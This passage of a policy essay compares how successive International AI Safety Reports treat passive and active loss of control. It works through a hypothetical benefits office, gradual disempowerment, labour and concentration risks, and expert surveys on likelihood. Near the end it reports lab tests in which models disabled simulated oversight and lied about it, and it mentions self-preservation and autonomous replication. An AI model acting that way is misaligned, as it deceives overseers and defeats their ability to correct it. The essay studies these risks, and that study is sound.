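| Nobody has a reason to check properly | No | Probably, if managers count completed cases |
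| People trust the system and need not check | No, she must review and sign | No, the rule still applies |
| Competition pushes delegation further | No | No, but a budget cut has had the same effect |

At 400 drafts a day, the office fits the description of the opacity route, but only because the drafts come too fast for one officer to review. This is partly a staffing problem. With nine more officers, each of the ten would again have 40 drafts a day, so an agency willing to hire may be able to manage the speed.

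The rule requiring the officer's signature blocks the trust route but achieves little. The 2025 Report's glossary defines a "human in the loop" as a requirement that people oversee and sign off on automated processes in critical areas. The officer still signs off on everything but has almost stopped overseeing, and an inspector who checked only the signatures would not notice.

Suppose instead that the workload had stayed at 40 but the agency had dropped the signature rule after a year with few complaints. The officer, who has come to trust the system, now opens a file only when a claimant appeals. She has plenty of time, and the decisions are easy to understand. The office now meets every condition of the trust route, so passive loss of control requires neither an overloaded reviewer nor a system that is hard to understand.

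The meaning of "meaningful oversight" is less clear when she does have 400 drafts. Suppose 5% of them contain an error that a proper check would reveal but a one-minute glance would not. If she glances at all 400, she finds none of the day's 20 errors. If she properly checks 40 at random and lets the other 360 through unread, she finds about two. Over 20 working days she would check 800 drafts and find about 40 errors, enough to estimate that the system's error rate is between 3.5% and 6.5%.

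With sampling, she no longer oversees nine decisions in ten, but she keeps a fairly good view of the system as a whole. The paragraph on passive loss of control does not specify which kind of oversight has to lapse. The 2025 Report defines control over an AI system, not over each decision it makes, so a well-run sampling scheme should probably count as oversight. It would still miss rare failures. An error that affects one claim in 10,000 would probably not appear in a month's sample, even if it badly hurt the claimant.

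Hurried reviews could also change the system itself. The 2025 Report describes a study in which an AI system learned from people who judged its summaries under time pressure. The summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and included fake quotations that the judges believed were real. If the benefits agency trained its system on the officer's one-minute approvals, the system might likewise learn to write drafts whose errors are hard to spot. The 2025 Report discusses the study as evidence about misalignment, which belongs to the active form of loss of control. But here the misalignment would arise because a reviewer had too little time, so the answer to the diagram's first question could change from no to yes without anyone noticing.

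### Has the office lost control?

The 2025 Report defines control as an ability, so in both versions of the example the agency has stopped exercising control but has not lost it. At 400 drafts a day, it can still hire reviewers, check a sample, slow the system down or switch it off. In the trust version, the officer could go back to reading the files tomorrow.

A defender of the passive paragraph could argue that this sets the bar too low, because people can halt a system that is acting in unwanted ways only if they notice the problem. That is a fair objection for an office where nobody checks anything, but claimants, courts and journalists can also bring errors to light, and the agency can then act. People lose the ability to halt such a system only in the strictest part of the opacity route, where no feasible number of people could follow its decisions.

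The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is even harder to meet, because it requires the systems to operate outside *anyone's* control, with no clear path to regaining it. If a single minister had the authority to suspend the benefits system and enough trained staff to clear the backlog, neither condition would hold.

The example needs a further step to meet the definition. Suppose that after ten years, the officers who knew how to decide claims have retired, the agency no longer trains new ones, and its records are in a form that only the system can use. The minister can still switch the system off, but then nobody can decide the next day's 400 claims. If only one agency is in this position, it can borrow staff from others, but the path to regaining control is much less clear if all of them are.

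Lost skills and dependence would explain why people could not resume overseeing AI, but the passive paragraph mentions neither. It explains only why they might stop. The most charitable reading is that it describes the beginning of a scenario and leaves the reader to imagine the end. This makes the paragraph consistent with the definition, but the 2025 Report still leaves out the part that would justify calling the process loss of control.

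The word "clear" gives the definition some flexibility. An agency that has not tried to work by hand for a decade may have a way to regain control without knowing it. On a literal reading, this uncertainty might be enough to meet the definition. The agency could make its path clearer by turning the system off for a day each year and seeing how its staff manage.

The definition also has no intermediate stages. Uuk and colleagues describe a scheme, proposed by Stix and others in 2025, that grades loss of control by how severe the consequences are and how hard they are to interrupt. Loss of control is a "deviation" if both are low. If the consequences are severe, it is "bounded" when people can still interrupt them and "strict" when they persist. The benefits office would start as a deviation at most, and the harm would become harder to interrupt as its staff forgot how to do the work. A graded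 scheme suits a slow process better because it can describe the years before the loss becomes irreversible, when intervening is still fairly easy.

A more radical option is to change what "control" refers to. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They complain that writers on loss of control rarely explain what control is. The 2025 Report does define it, but only in terms of what people can do to an AI system, not their ability to achieve goals in general.

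Chin and colleagues say that staying in control requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. People can lose control without any AI system gaining it, such as when their decision-making skills fade after long use of AI, or when an organisation cuts staff because it wrongly believes AI can replace them.

This account shows more exactly what fails in the benefits office and when. At 400 drafts a day, the officer can no longer sense most errors, though she can still decide a claim and the agency can still intervene. Ten years later, the staff can no longer decide claims either. The off switch works throughout, but if the agency's goal is to pay the right people the right amount, the agency has been losing control since the workload rose.

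Chin and colleagues define loss of control so broadly that, as they accept, it already happens and has for a long time. An understaffed office that loses its paper files would qualify, even without any AI. Their definition fits the passive form far better than the 2025 Report's does, but it no longer singles out the cases that people cannot reverse, which are the ones that make loss of control alarming.

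### The two reports side by side

The 2025 Report describes slow loss of control more specifically than the interim report did, though the topic's share of the loss-of-control section fell from about 7% to about 3%. The 2025 definition no longer depends on AI agents, so it can cover a system that only drafts decisions. The 2025 Report also explains more clearly how people stop checking, but it does not improve on the interim report's explanation of why they could not reverse course.

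| | Interim Report, May 2024 | 2025 Report, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the slow form | None | "Passive" loss of control |
| Definition of control | People can meaningfully determine or constrain a system's behaviour | People can oversee a system and adjust or halt it |
| Definition of loss of control | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm | One or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it |
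| Why people delegate | Economic pressure | Competition, which can push delegation further than people would otherwise choose |
| Why oversight lapses | Over-reliance on agents | Decisions are too opaque, complex or fast, or people trust the system and need not check it |
| Why people cannot take decisions back | No explanation | No explanation |
| Where it might happen | Government, the military and the courts | Companies and governments in general |
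| Space in the loss-of-control section | About 110 of 1,500 words, plus part of a sentence in the summary box | About 120 of 3,700 words, plus one branch of a diagram and two brief remarks |

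## Which parts of slow failure were filed under other risks?

The Interim Report and the 2025 Report cover much of what worries writers on slow failure, but outside their sections on loss of control. They have separate passages on job losses, dependence on a few suppliers and pressure to cut corners, some in the chapter on systemic risks and others in chapters on what makes AI risks hard to manage.

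The 2025 Report treats broad societal effects of deployment as systemic risks. An agency that can no longer decide benefit claims without its software fits this category at least as well as it fits malfunctions, because the software works. But the chapter's six topics don't include this kind of dependence. Both reports cover the labour market, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. Neither has a systemic-risk section on government, the courts or culture.

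### Work and wages

Both reports cite an estimate that general-purpose AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. "Affect" covers jobs in which AI helps workers as well as those in which it replaces them, so the estimate is not a forecast of job losses. The share is higher in advanced economies because more people there do cognitive work.

According to the Interim Report, many economists expected AI to have modest effects on the wider economy over the next decade, while some expected substantial effects within five to ten years. Those who were less worried pointed out that over 60% of workers in 2018 had job titles unknown in 1940. The 2025 Report describes a similar split and attributes it to different expectations about how fast AI will improve and how much work it could automate, and how soon.

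Near-total automation is the most important scenario for slow failure, because only then would the economy stop needing most people. The Interim Report describes a small body of research that assumes AI can do virtually all knowledge work more cheaply than people. In these models, wages could collapse across many sectors and far fewer people would work. The Interim Report calls such extreme scenarios "relatively fringe" among economists. The 2025 Report, published eight months later, attributes to "some researchers" the view that automation might leave little work available, and calls this view controversial. In the 2026 Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) present a similar argument about falling wages and employment as one side of a disagreement among economists, without calling it fringe or controversial.

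The scenario was thus described in more respectable terms from one edition to the next. This is weak evidence that economists changed their minds, since none of the labour sections cites a poll on the question. Calling a view "controversial" is also different from calling it "fringe", because a controversial view can be held by few people or many.

The interim edition adds that some demand for human workers might survive even near-total automation, because of consumer preferences and for "ethical or control-related reasons". That is, some people might keep their jobs so that humans stay in charge. Writers on slow failure doubt this, because a company that pays people to supervise its machines has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. The 2025 labour section drops the remark about control and says instead that regulation and a preference for human-made goods might soften the impact, at least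 at first.

Employment data up to early 2026 do not show that the economy can function without human workers. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from the United States and Denmark that found no relationship between overall employment and either the use of AI or an occupation's exposure to it. This was despite rapid adoption. In December 2024, 30% of American workers used general-purpose AI, and by the middle of the following year 46% did.

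The effects on particular groups are clearer. In the American occupations most exposed to AI, employment of younger workers has fallen since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while employment of older workers has held steady or grown. A British study found that highly exposed firms had slowed their hiring, especially for junior posts. Demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, but demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Most research of this kind measures exposure, meaning whether AI could help with or do a job's tasks, rather than actual use, so something else that affected the same occupations at the same time could explain part of the pattern.

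If the decline in junior posts lasts, it could affect control as well as pay, because people learn to do senior work by first doing junior work. An employer that stops hiring trainees may have nobody in ten years who can check what its software does. The labour section of the 2025 report cites a related study in which ChatGPT improved some of its users' abilities, but most of the skills and knowledge disappeared once they lost access. The section treats this as a question about productivity and worker skills, not about oversight.

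The reports treat automated management in a similar way. Narrow AI systems already assign tasks, monitor productivity and evaluate staff in warehouses and call centres, and they can influence who gets hired or fired. Many employers adopt these systems without testing them enough or fully understanding how they affect staff. This is close to the start of passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions and check them poorly. Critch's Production Web begins the same way. The 2025 Report discusses the harm to workers' wellbeing and autonomy, but not whether managers still understand how their company runs.

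### From lost wages to lost influence

Both reports discuss falling demand for labour as a source of inequality, but neither connects it with a loss of political influence. Workers' share of global income fell by about six percentage points between 1980 and 2022, and further automation could shift more income to owners of capital. Most capital income goes to the top tenth of earners. People with less to spend also have less influence over what the economy produces, but the reports treat this as a problem of distribution.

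The reports come closer to describing lost influence when they discuss poorer countries. The 2025 Report warns that these countries may come to depend on foreign models and computing power, and that their governments will have to consider what this means for "regional autonomy". The Interim Report mentions a concern that AI systems used worldwide mainly reflect the values and goals of large Western corporations. In both cases people lose influence to other people, but in slow failure there may be nobody who gains it.

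*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) connects work and power, which the labour sections do not. It appeared in January 2025, the same month as the 2025 Report, whose drafters had finished writing on 5 December 2024 and so could hardly have discussed it. However, Critch, Christiano, and Hendrycks and colleagues had published related arguments earlier.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies and states serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems also need people in order to function. The second reason is easy to miss because it has never been absent. If AI replaces human labour, the second reason weakens, and the first weakens with it. For a state, the argument runs as follows:

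1. AI systems do more of the work, so more tax revenue comes from their profits and less from wages.
2. The government has less reason to educate citizens or keep them productive, because their work no longer pays for it.
3. It also needs fewer soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom might refuse an order.
4. Automated surveillance makes protest easier to predict and prevent.
5. Elections may continue, but ignoring the voters costs the government less.

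The main evidence for the first two steps is an analogy with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens, so they can act more independently of them. Norway is a counterexample, with great oil wealth and a healthy democracy, although it was a democracy before it found the oil. Pensioners also earn little from work, yet politicians in many countries are careful not to offend them.

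Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway and the pensioners' governments still depend on millions of people who work, pay taxes and staff the police. Nobody has observed a state that needs almost none of its citizens, so the disagreement is partly about whether voters would keep their influence over such a state. Strong courts and a free press might preserve that influence for a long time. But there is more reason to worry if governments extended rights mainly because they needed workers and soldiers.

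Later research included job losses in loss of control. In the flowchart of gradual loss of control in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), capable AI spreads widely, displaces people from viable jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Economists who disagree about near-total automation are partly disagreeing about that assumption. If AI never learns to do nearly all work more cheaply than humans, employers and governments will still need many people, and the argument that people will lose their leverage becomes much weaker.

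### When many organisations share one system

The sections on market concentration also deal with dependence, but mainly with what happens when something breaks. Their argument has five steps:

1. A leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so few companies can build one.
2. Those companies gain further advantages from scale and from data about their users, which makes it harder for newcomers to catch up.
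3. Banks, hospitals and security services come to rely on the same few models.
4. A flaw in one of those models is then present in every organisation that uses it.
5. A single cyberattack or bug can cause them all to fail together, and since the sectors depend on one another, the damage spreads.

The failure need not be technical. The Interim Report gives the example of several banks that rely on the same model and unintentionally make similar choices, which could destabilise a market even if each choice looked sensible on its own.

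Sharing a model makes it more likely that many institutions will fail at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten banks has a 1% chance per year of making a disastrous lending error. If they use separate models whose errors are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. If they share one model and always fail together, the chance is 1 in 100. The average is one bank failure every ten years either way, but a country can cope with one failed bank far more easily than with ten at once. Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed models sometimes process information in similar ways, so buying from different suppliers may help less than this calculation suggests.

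This argument applies even if oversight never lapses. A hospital could check every recommendation its model makes and still be helpless when the service goes down. Recovery is usually possible, because the supplier can restore the service or correct the model for every customer at once, unless customers run their own copies. Passive loss of control, by contrast, can cause harm while every system keeps running, and it could happen in a country with a hundred competing suppliers. Concentration might even make intervention easier, since a government would have only a few companies to deal with.

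In its chapter on risk management, the 2025 Report warns that critical sectors may come to depend so heavily on a few AI companies that governments feel obliged to rescue them, for example with bailouts. A company that expects to be rescued may then take greater risks, although the evidence for this effect is mixed. The Report uses this argument only to predict how the company will behave, but the same dependence would also make it hard for a government to switch off the company's systems. That would help explain why people could not take back decisions they had delegated, which the paragraph on passive loss of control does not explain.

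### Competition

Section 4.4.2 of the Interim Report describes four societal factors that make many AI risks worse. Developers competing for customers have limited incentives to reduce risks, regulation lags behind the technology, legal responsibility is hard to establish, and it is difficult to track how people train and use AI systems. Countries may also weaken their rules to attract AI companies.

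Section 3.2.2 of the 2025 Report discusses competition in more detail. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, while answering one query is thought to cost a few cents. The first company with a better model can therefore serve a large market cheaply, and it may gain more from releasing early than from further safety tests. Early commercial airlines with thin profit margins sometimes cut corners on safety for similar reasons. The 2025 Report acknowledges that direct studies of safety spending in the AI market are lacking, and that a company could lose its reputation by releasing a dangerous product.

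The loss-of-control section refers readers to this discussion when it warns that competing developers may do too little safety work. The warning applies only if avoiding loss of control takes a lot of work. A company that buys AI is instead tempted to save money on the people who check it.

The labour section of the 2025 report covers competition among the companies that buy AI. AI agents could complete long sequences of tasks without human involvement, and firms in competitive markets would have a strong incentive to use them. The section warns that jobs and wages might then change too fast for policymakers to help workers adapt. It does not mention that fewer people would be left to notice the agents' mistakes. The paragraph on passive loss of control mentions competitive pressure to delegate but does not refer to the labour section.

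The 2025 Report also discusses delayed and gradual harm outside the loss-of-control section. It cites economic theory suggesting that companies spend too little on prevention when the consequences of their actions are long delayed. In the section on open-weight models, which anyone can download, it warns of a "boiling frog" scenario. Each release might add only a little risk compared with what was already available, so nobody objects, but the total could become unacceptable. Christiano's slow failure has the same structure, but the 2025 Report applies the idea to releasing models rather than handing over decisions.

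### Links between the sections

Both reports contain many cross-references. Apart from those about capabilities, evaluations and training methods, these are the main ones that connect loss of control with the topics in this section:

| Report | Reference in the section on | Points to | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | Loss of control | Technical and societal risk factors | These factors may affect the risk of losing control |
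| Interim Report | Technical risk factors | Loss of control | Agents reduce human involvement and oversight |
| 2025 Report | Loss of control | Societal challenges | Competition may leave too little safety work done |
| 2025 Report | Loss of control | Malicious use and market concentration | AI could cause a catastrophe without any loss of control |
| 2025 Report | Technical challenges | Loss of control | Agents could add to the risk if their capabilities advance significantly |

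In both reports, the sections on labour and loss of control do not mention each other's subject. The remark about catastrophe without loss of control mentions market concentration, but as a separate cause of catastrophe. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, by contrast, such problems worsen one another and contribute to the same collapse.

In its reference about agents, the Interim Report treats reduced oversight as itself relevant to loss of control. The 2025 Report also explains that delegating more to agents reduces oversight, but it links this to accidents and refers readers to the section on reliability. It mentions loss of control only later in the same paragraph, as something to which much more capable agents might contribute. A reader who followed the references from delegation would therefore find the material on unreliable products but not the paragraph on passive loss of control.

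Writers on slow failure connect several of these topics in ways that neither report does. Besides the link between work and political leverage, Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies made rich by automation would use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in human skills because they expect AI to replace them, which makes that replacement more necessary. The reports' environmental sections, which count the energy and water that data centres use, are also relevant because Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI systems outbidding people for energy, land and raw materials.

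### Reasons to keep the risks apart

Giving each risk its own section makes sense, partly because few people could judge all the evidence. Labour economists have payroll records and surveys of AI use, specialists in market concentration can examine market shares and shared suppliers, and loss-of-control researchers test models for deception or attempts to evade oversight. The remedies also differ, and governments can adopt them without a theory of how civilisation might lose control. A labour ministry can pay for retraining, though evidence that it works is limited, and a regulator can require audits or technical standards for widely used models.

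Separating the topics also lets readers accept the stronger claims without accepting the weaker ones. A finding that firms hire fewer junior staff is useful whether or not voters will one day lose their influence. If the reports had presented it as the first step towards human disempowerment, readers who rejected that prediction might have dismissed the finding too. Bengio and colleagues later kept the topics separate but rearranged them. They kept only the labour market and a new section on human autonomy under systemic risks, and moved shared points of failure into the risk management chapter, which already covered competition.

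When a report treats risks separately, a remedy for one may worsen another without any section covering the conflict. Suppose AI takes over most paid work and the government taxes the profits to give everyone a generous income. This could succeed as a labour policy, since nobody would be poor. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue. If they are right that the state's dependence on citizens gives them leverage over it, the policy that prevented poverty would also make citizens less able to oppose the government.

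## How did the reports record disagreement about likelihood?

None of the three editions gives a probability for loss of control. The Interim Report's glossary defines an AI risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its severity. On probability, though, each edition contains little more than a few sentences about disagreement among experts, and the wording changed each time.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
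|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who doubt it | Implausible | Implausible | Implausible |
| Experts in between | A "low-likelihood" risk that deserves consideration because it is severe | A "modest-likelihood" risk that deserves consideration because it could be severe | No separate group |
| Experts who worry most | Likely | Likely | Likely enough to merit attention, given the possible severity |
| Period | None | "The next several years", except in the section's opening box | None |
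| Kind of loss of control | Not specified | Active in the body text, not specified in the summaries | Active, according to a footnote |
| Main reason for disagreement | No agreed method for assessing likelihood | Mixed evidence about AI capabilities and their use | Different expectations about capabilities, behaviour and deployment |
| Current systems | No significant risk | Not capable of undermining human control | Lack the necessary capabilities |

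A reader cannot tell from these statements who belongs to each group or how large each group is. Three groups introduced as "some", "some" and "others" might each include a third of the field, or one might consist of a dozen people.

The 2026 Report cites six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are not. These counts are a poor guide to how common each view is. Two of the four sceptical works appear from their titles to be reviews of other people's arguments. One of the first six is Critch and Russell's taxonomy, which includes the Production Web. The Report therefore cites a work about slow failure in support of one side of a debate that its own footnote limits to active loss of control.

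The 2025 report did not explain why "low-likelihood" became "modest-likelihood", which looks like a rise, and neither report defined its term. Experts in the middle group may have become more worried in the eight months between the reports, or an editor may have felt that "low" sounded dismissive. Without numbers, the change in wording is not evidence for either explanation.

The 2026 edition dropped the middle group. Its description of the worried group combines a judgement about probability with one about how much severity should count, so the group could include both someone who puts the chance of loss of control at 2% and someone who puts it at 70%. The edition no longer records whether any expert considers loss of control more likely than not.

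The body text of the 2026 Report also moves from the likelihood of losing control to the plausibility of catastrophe. Control could be lost without a catastrophe, especially in a slow failure. An expert might expect governments to become unable to run their services without AI, but most people to live comfortably afterwards. This expert would consider loss of control likely but extinction implausible, and would fit neither side of the disagreement.

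### Which kind of loss of control, and by when?

The 2025 Report describes the disagreement in three places, with a different scope in each. In the executive summary, experts disagree about loss of control within the next several years. In the box that opens the loss-of-control section, they disagree about loss of control in general, with no time frame. Only the body text specifies *active* loss of control in the next several years. The summary also omits "active" when it describes the agreement about current systems. A minister who read only the summary would conclude that experts had been asked about every form of loss of control, but the body text covers only the active form.

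The period a likelihood judgement covers matters as much as its qualifier. In the invented benefits office described earlier, ten years passed before the last officers who could decide a claim had retired. An expert who expected the same thing to happen in most ministries by 2060 could truthfully call loss of control in the next several years implausible, and would then count as a sceptic. The page of key findings makes this confusion more likely by contrasting experts who think risks such as loss of control are decades away with experts who think AI could cause harm on a societal scale within a few years. This makes a disagreement about timing look much like one about whether the harm will happen at all.

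A short period makes some sense for active loss of control, because the drafters linked it to the speed of AI progress. If progress is extremely rapid, they wrote, nobody can rule out that AI will develop the necessary capabilities within several years. If progress is slower, AI is unlikely to develop them in that time. This is the section's most definite statement about likelihood. Although the drafters did not say so, anyone who accepts it and still thinks active loss of control is likely in the next several years must expect extremely rapid progress.

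Passive loss of control does not depend on those capabilities, so the statement does not apply to it. No edition contains a comparable statement about passive loss of control. Such a statement would have to name other conditions, such as whether agencies keep enough trained staff to check decisions or can still work without the software.

None of the three editions records an estimate, in numbers or in words, of how likely passive loss of control is. The Interim Report comes closest, with its remark that entrusting AI with increasingly critical responsibilities could increase the risk of loss of control, but it doesn't indicate how high the risk is to begin with. The 2025 Report notes only that researchers have studied passive scenarios very little. In its section on human autonomy, the 2026 Report mentions the argument that weaker decision-making skills could make people less able to oversee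 AI in critical sectors, and that many small losses of autonomy could add up to wider social effects. It calls these possibilities "highly speculative", which describes the evidence for them, and a risk with little evidence may still turn out to be likely.

The drafters had a good reason not to make up a figure, because a probability needs an event that people can recognise when it happens. If an AI system copies itself to servers outside its developer's control, investigators can date the event. There is no such date when a country slowly becomes unable to pay benefits without AI, so two experts who expected the same future might give different probabilities because they chose different points at which to count control as lost. Forecasters could solve this by choosing a measurable threshold, such as half of a country's benefits agencies being unable to process a week's claims with their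 AI systems switched off.

Leaving out the passive form can also mislead readers who find a range of views on loss of control and a firm assurance that today's systems lack the capabilities for it. They may assume that these statements cover the passive form too, or that experts considered it and found it improbable.

### Why the experts disagree

According to the Interim Report, the disagreement was hard to resolve because researchers had no agreed method for assessing the likelihood of loss of control or for predicting when AI would have the relevant capabilities. The main open questions were whether developers would build sufficiently capable agents in the medium term, and whether technical and governance solutions would arrive in time. The Interim Report added that expert opinion could offer some guidance where research was lacking, but could not replace research.

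The executive summary of the same edition gives a different explanation. It says that people often disagree about loss of control, large-scale job losses and AI-enabled attacks because they have different expectations about what steps society will take against these risks and how well those steps will work. Of the reasons in the three editions, this one fits passive loss of control best. Whether oversight lapses depends heavily on what institutions do, so two experts with identical views of the technology could disagree completely about the outcome.

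The 2025 Report attributed the disagreement to mixed evidence about whether AI systems will develop capabilities that undermine human control and whether they would use them. It said that people would probably find it harder to give AI systems reliable feedback as tasks become more complex, which could make misalignment worse. It also said that training with human feedback had already reduced some forms of misalignment, such as offensive outputs, and that researchers were developing ways for AI to help people give better feedback. Better evidence on these questions would narrow the disagreement about active loss of control, but experts could still disagree about how much people will delegate to AI systems and whether they will keep checking the systems' work.

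The 2026 Report adds deployment to capabilities and behavioural tendencies. It draws attention to how critical the systems around an AI are, what resources it can access and what it is permitted to do. Economic incentives and the hope of a lasting advantage from early adoption influence decisions about deployment. Two experts might therefore agree about a model's capabilities and tendencies but disagree about the risk because only one expects companies to put it in charge of a power grid.

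The reports treated deployment as giving a misaligned system the opportunity to undermine human control. But letting AI run a power grid also means delegating to it, so records of what organisations hand over to AI, and with what permissions, would help researchers study both active and passive loss of control. These records would not show whether anyone still checked the system's work, so researchers would have to measure that separately.

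### The one signed dissent

Only the Interim Report has a page of differing views. The page lists two points, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, who was Ireland's nominee to the 32-member Expert Advisory Panel.

He found the general tone excessively negative. He acknowledged that the text describes the future of AI as open, but feared that its language could suggest a bleak outlook for humanity whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken its influence on policymakers. He asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and to include regulatory approaches alongside technical ones. He also called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

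Seoighe does not mention loss of control or dispute a statement about likelihood in either point. His second point touches on slow failure, since people might gradually lose skills or influence in schools and democratic institutions. But he asked for an assessment of social effects and did not argue that they could add up to a loss of control. His first point would, if anything, have been a reason for the drafters to write less about worst cases.

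Neither the 2025 Report nor the 2026 edition has a page of differing views. In the 2025 edition, the contributors state that they still disagree on several questions, "minor and major", but they do not list them. The reports record disagreement about likelihood without naming who holds each view, and the only signed objection in any edition is about something else.

### What a survey adds

Researchers had measured part of this disagreement before the first edition appeared. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They asked some respondents for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Other respondents, chosen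 at random, received one of two broader questions about the same outcome.

| Cause of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, from any cause | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

A median of 10% means that at least half of the respondents gave 10% or more. The mean is almost twice as high because some people gave very large numbers, and the middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points. These figures are far more informative than three unnamed groups, and they can be compared over time, unlike the labels "low-likelihood" and "modest-likelihood". In a 2022 survey, 162 researchers answered the same question with the same median and a mean of 20.5%, so opinion had hardly changed.

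The question doesn't specify a mechanism, so a respondent could have imagined AI systems that resist people, people who have forgotten how to manage without AI, or both. It also has no deadline, which suits a slow process better than "the next several years". In these respects it comes closer to covering passive loss of control than any of the reports' own statements. But it counts only loss of control that ends in extinction or something comparably bad, and no one can tell how much of the 10% refers to passive loss of control.

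Other answers in the survey bear more directly on passive loss of control. Grace and colleagues asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, and only 20% of 912 respondents thought this more likely than not. They also asked about eleven traits that at least some leading systems might have in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait whose median answer fell below an even chance. So the respondents tended to expect systems to be opaque, which could make oversight lapse, but were more doubtful that systems would seek power, as they do in many active scenarios. The respondents did not say whether people would keep overseeing systems they could not understand.

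There are good reasons not to treat the survey's probabilities as measurements. The most obvious is that, in the table, the narrower question received higher answers than the broader one. Extinction caused by an inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it cannot be more probable than the whole category. With groups of this size, chance would produce such a gap between the means less than 1% of the time. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

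Grace and colleagues found an even larger effect of wording on forecasts of automation. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when they asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. They also cite research in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Percentages in this field are therefore less precise than they look, because they partly reflect the wording of the question.

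The choice of respondents is another problem, and it is especially serious for slow failure. Only 15% of those invited took part, which is not unusual for a large expert survey but leaves room for bias. The respondents were AI experts, and Grace and colleagues point out that they may lack expertise in forecasting or in the non-technical factors that affect AI's path. For example, whether a tax office keeps enough trained staff to check its software depends on budgets, labour law and management. A useful survey on passive loss of control would also include auditors, senior civil servants and people who study how organisations use automation.

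The 2026 Report cites the survey, along with a 2025 survey of AI experts by Field, to show that experts disagree, but it doesn't give either survey's figures on loss of control. It does give numerical estimates in its chapter on future capabilities, which reports a pilot study of the chance that AI progress would speed up enough to fit six years of advances into two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. People will be able to check those estimates within the next few years, but they could not check an estimate of permanent disempowerment in the same way.

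### The climate panel's approach

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, compromises between vague words and exact figures by using everyday terms that each stand for a fixed range of probabilities.

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
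| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

On this scale, the median answer about inability to control AI would count as "unlikely" and barely qualify as "very unlikely". Most people would still want a government to prepare for a 10% chance of extinction. Using the scale would have made this clear by separating probability from severity, which the 2024 and 2025 reports combined in a single phrase when describing the middle group. Using it would also have clarified whether "modest" meant a higher probability than "low".

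The IPCC also rates how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree. Unless it states otherwise, a likelihood term implies high confidence in the finding. Loss of control would probably not receive a likelihood term by this standard. Climate scientists can test their models against past temperatures, but there is no record of past losses of control over advanced AI for testing forecasts.

Confidence ratings would still have been useful. For active loss of control, the reports could have described the evidence as limited and agreement as low. For the passive form, they could have described the evidence as limited and said that nobody had measured agreement. This would have required no new research and would have shown policymakers that the missing estimate reflected a lack of knowledge.

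### Does the agreement about current systems still hold?

All three editions record disagreement about the future but agreement that existing AI systems are not capable enough to cause loss of control. The 2026 Report also describes improvement in several relevant areas. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. The length of software tasks that AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months. Agents still failed at longer tasks and could not reliably copy themselves to new computers.

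An October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues examines how good such evidence is. Three of its authors independently rated whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, covered the whole of that property, and produced results that would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote. If a study had a serious enough weakness on any of these points, they classed its evidence as "speculative", however striking the result.

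Uuk and colleagues rated the overall case for loss of control "weakly plausible", and gave the same rating to six of the eight properties they examined, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the two available studies had conflicting results. No study scored highly on whether its results would apply in the real world. They stress that their labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities, so "weakly plausible" does not mean "improbable". They add that for the most dangerous abilities, strong real-world evidence may be impossible to collect responsibly.

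The review's rating for situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, shows how much such judgements depend on method and date. The review rated it "weakly implausible" because the evidence was on balance against it, including the study with the strongest method. Two studies supported it but could not rule out that models had memorised facts about themselves. With stricter scoring the rating would have been "highly implausible", and with more generous scoring it could have been "weakly plausible". Yet eight months earlier, the 2026 Report had stated that leading models regularly recognised when they were being tested. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, which it describes as a generation behind the most capable ones, so it is a better guide to the standard of research than to the abilities of AI in late 2026.

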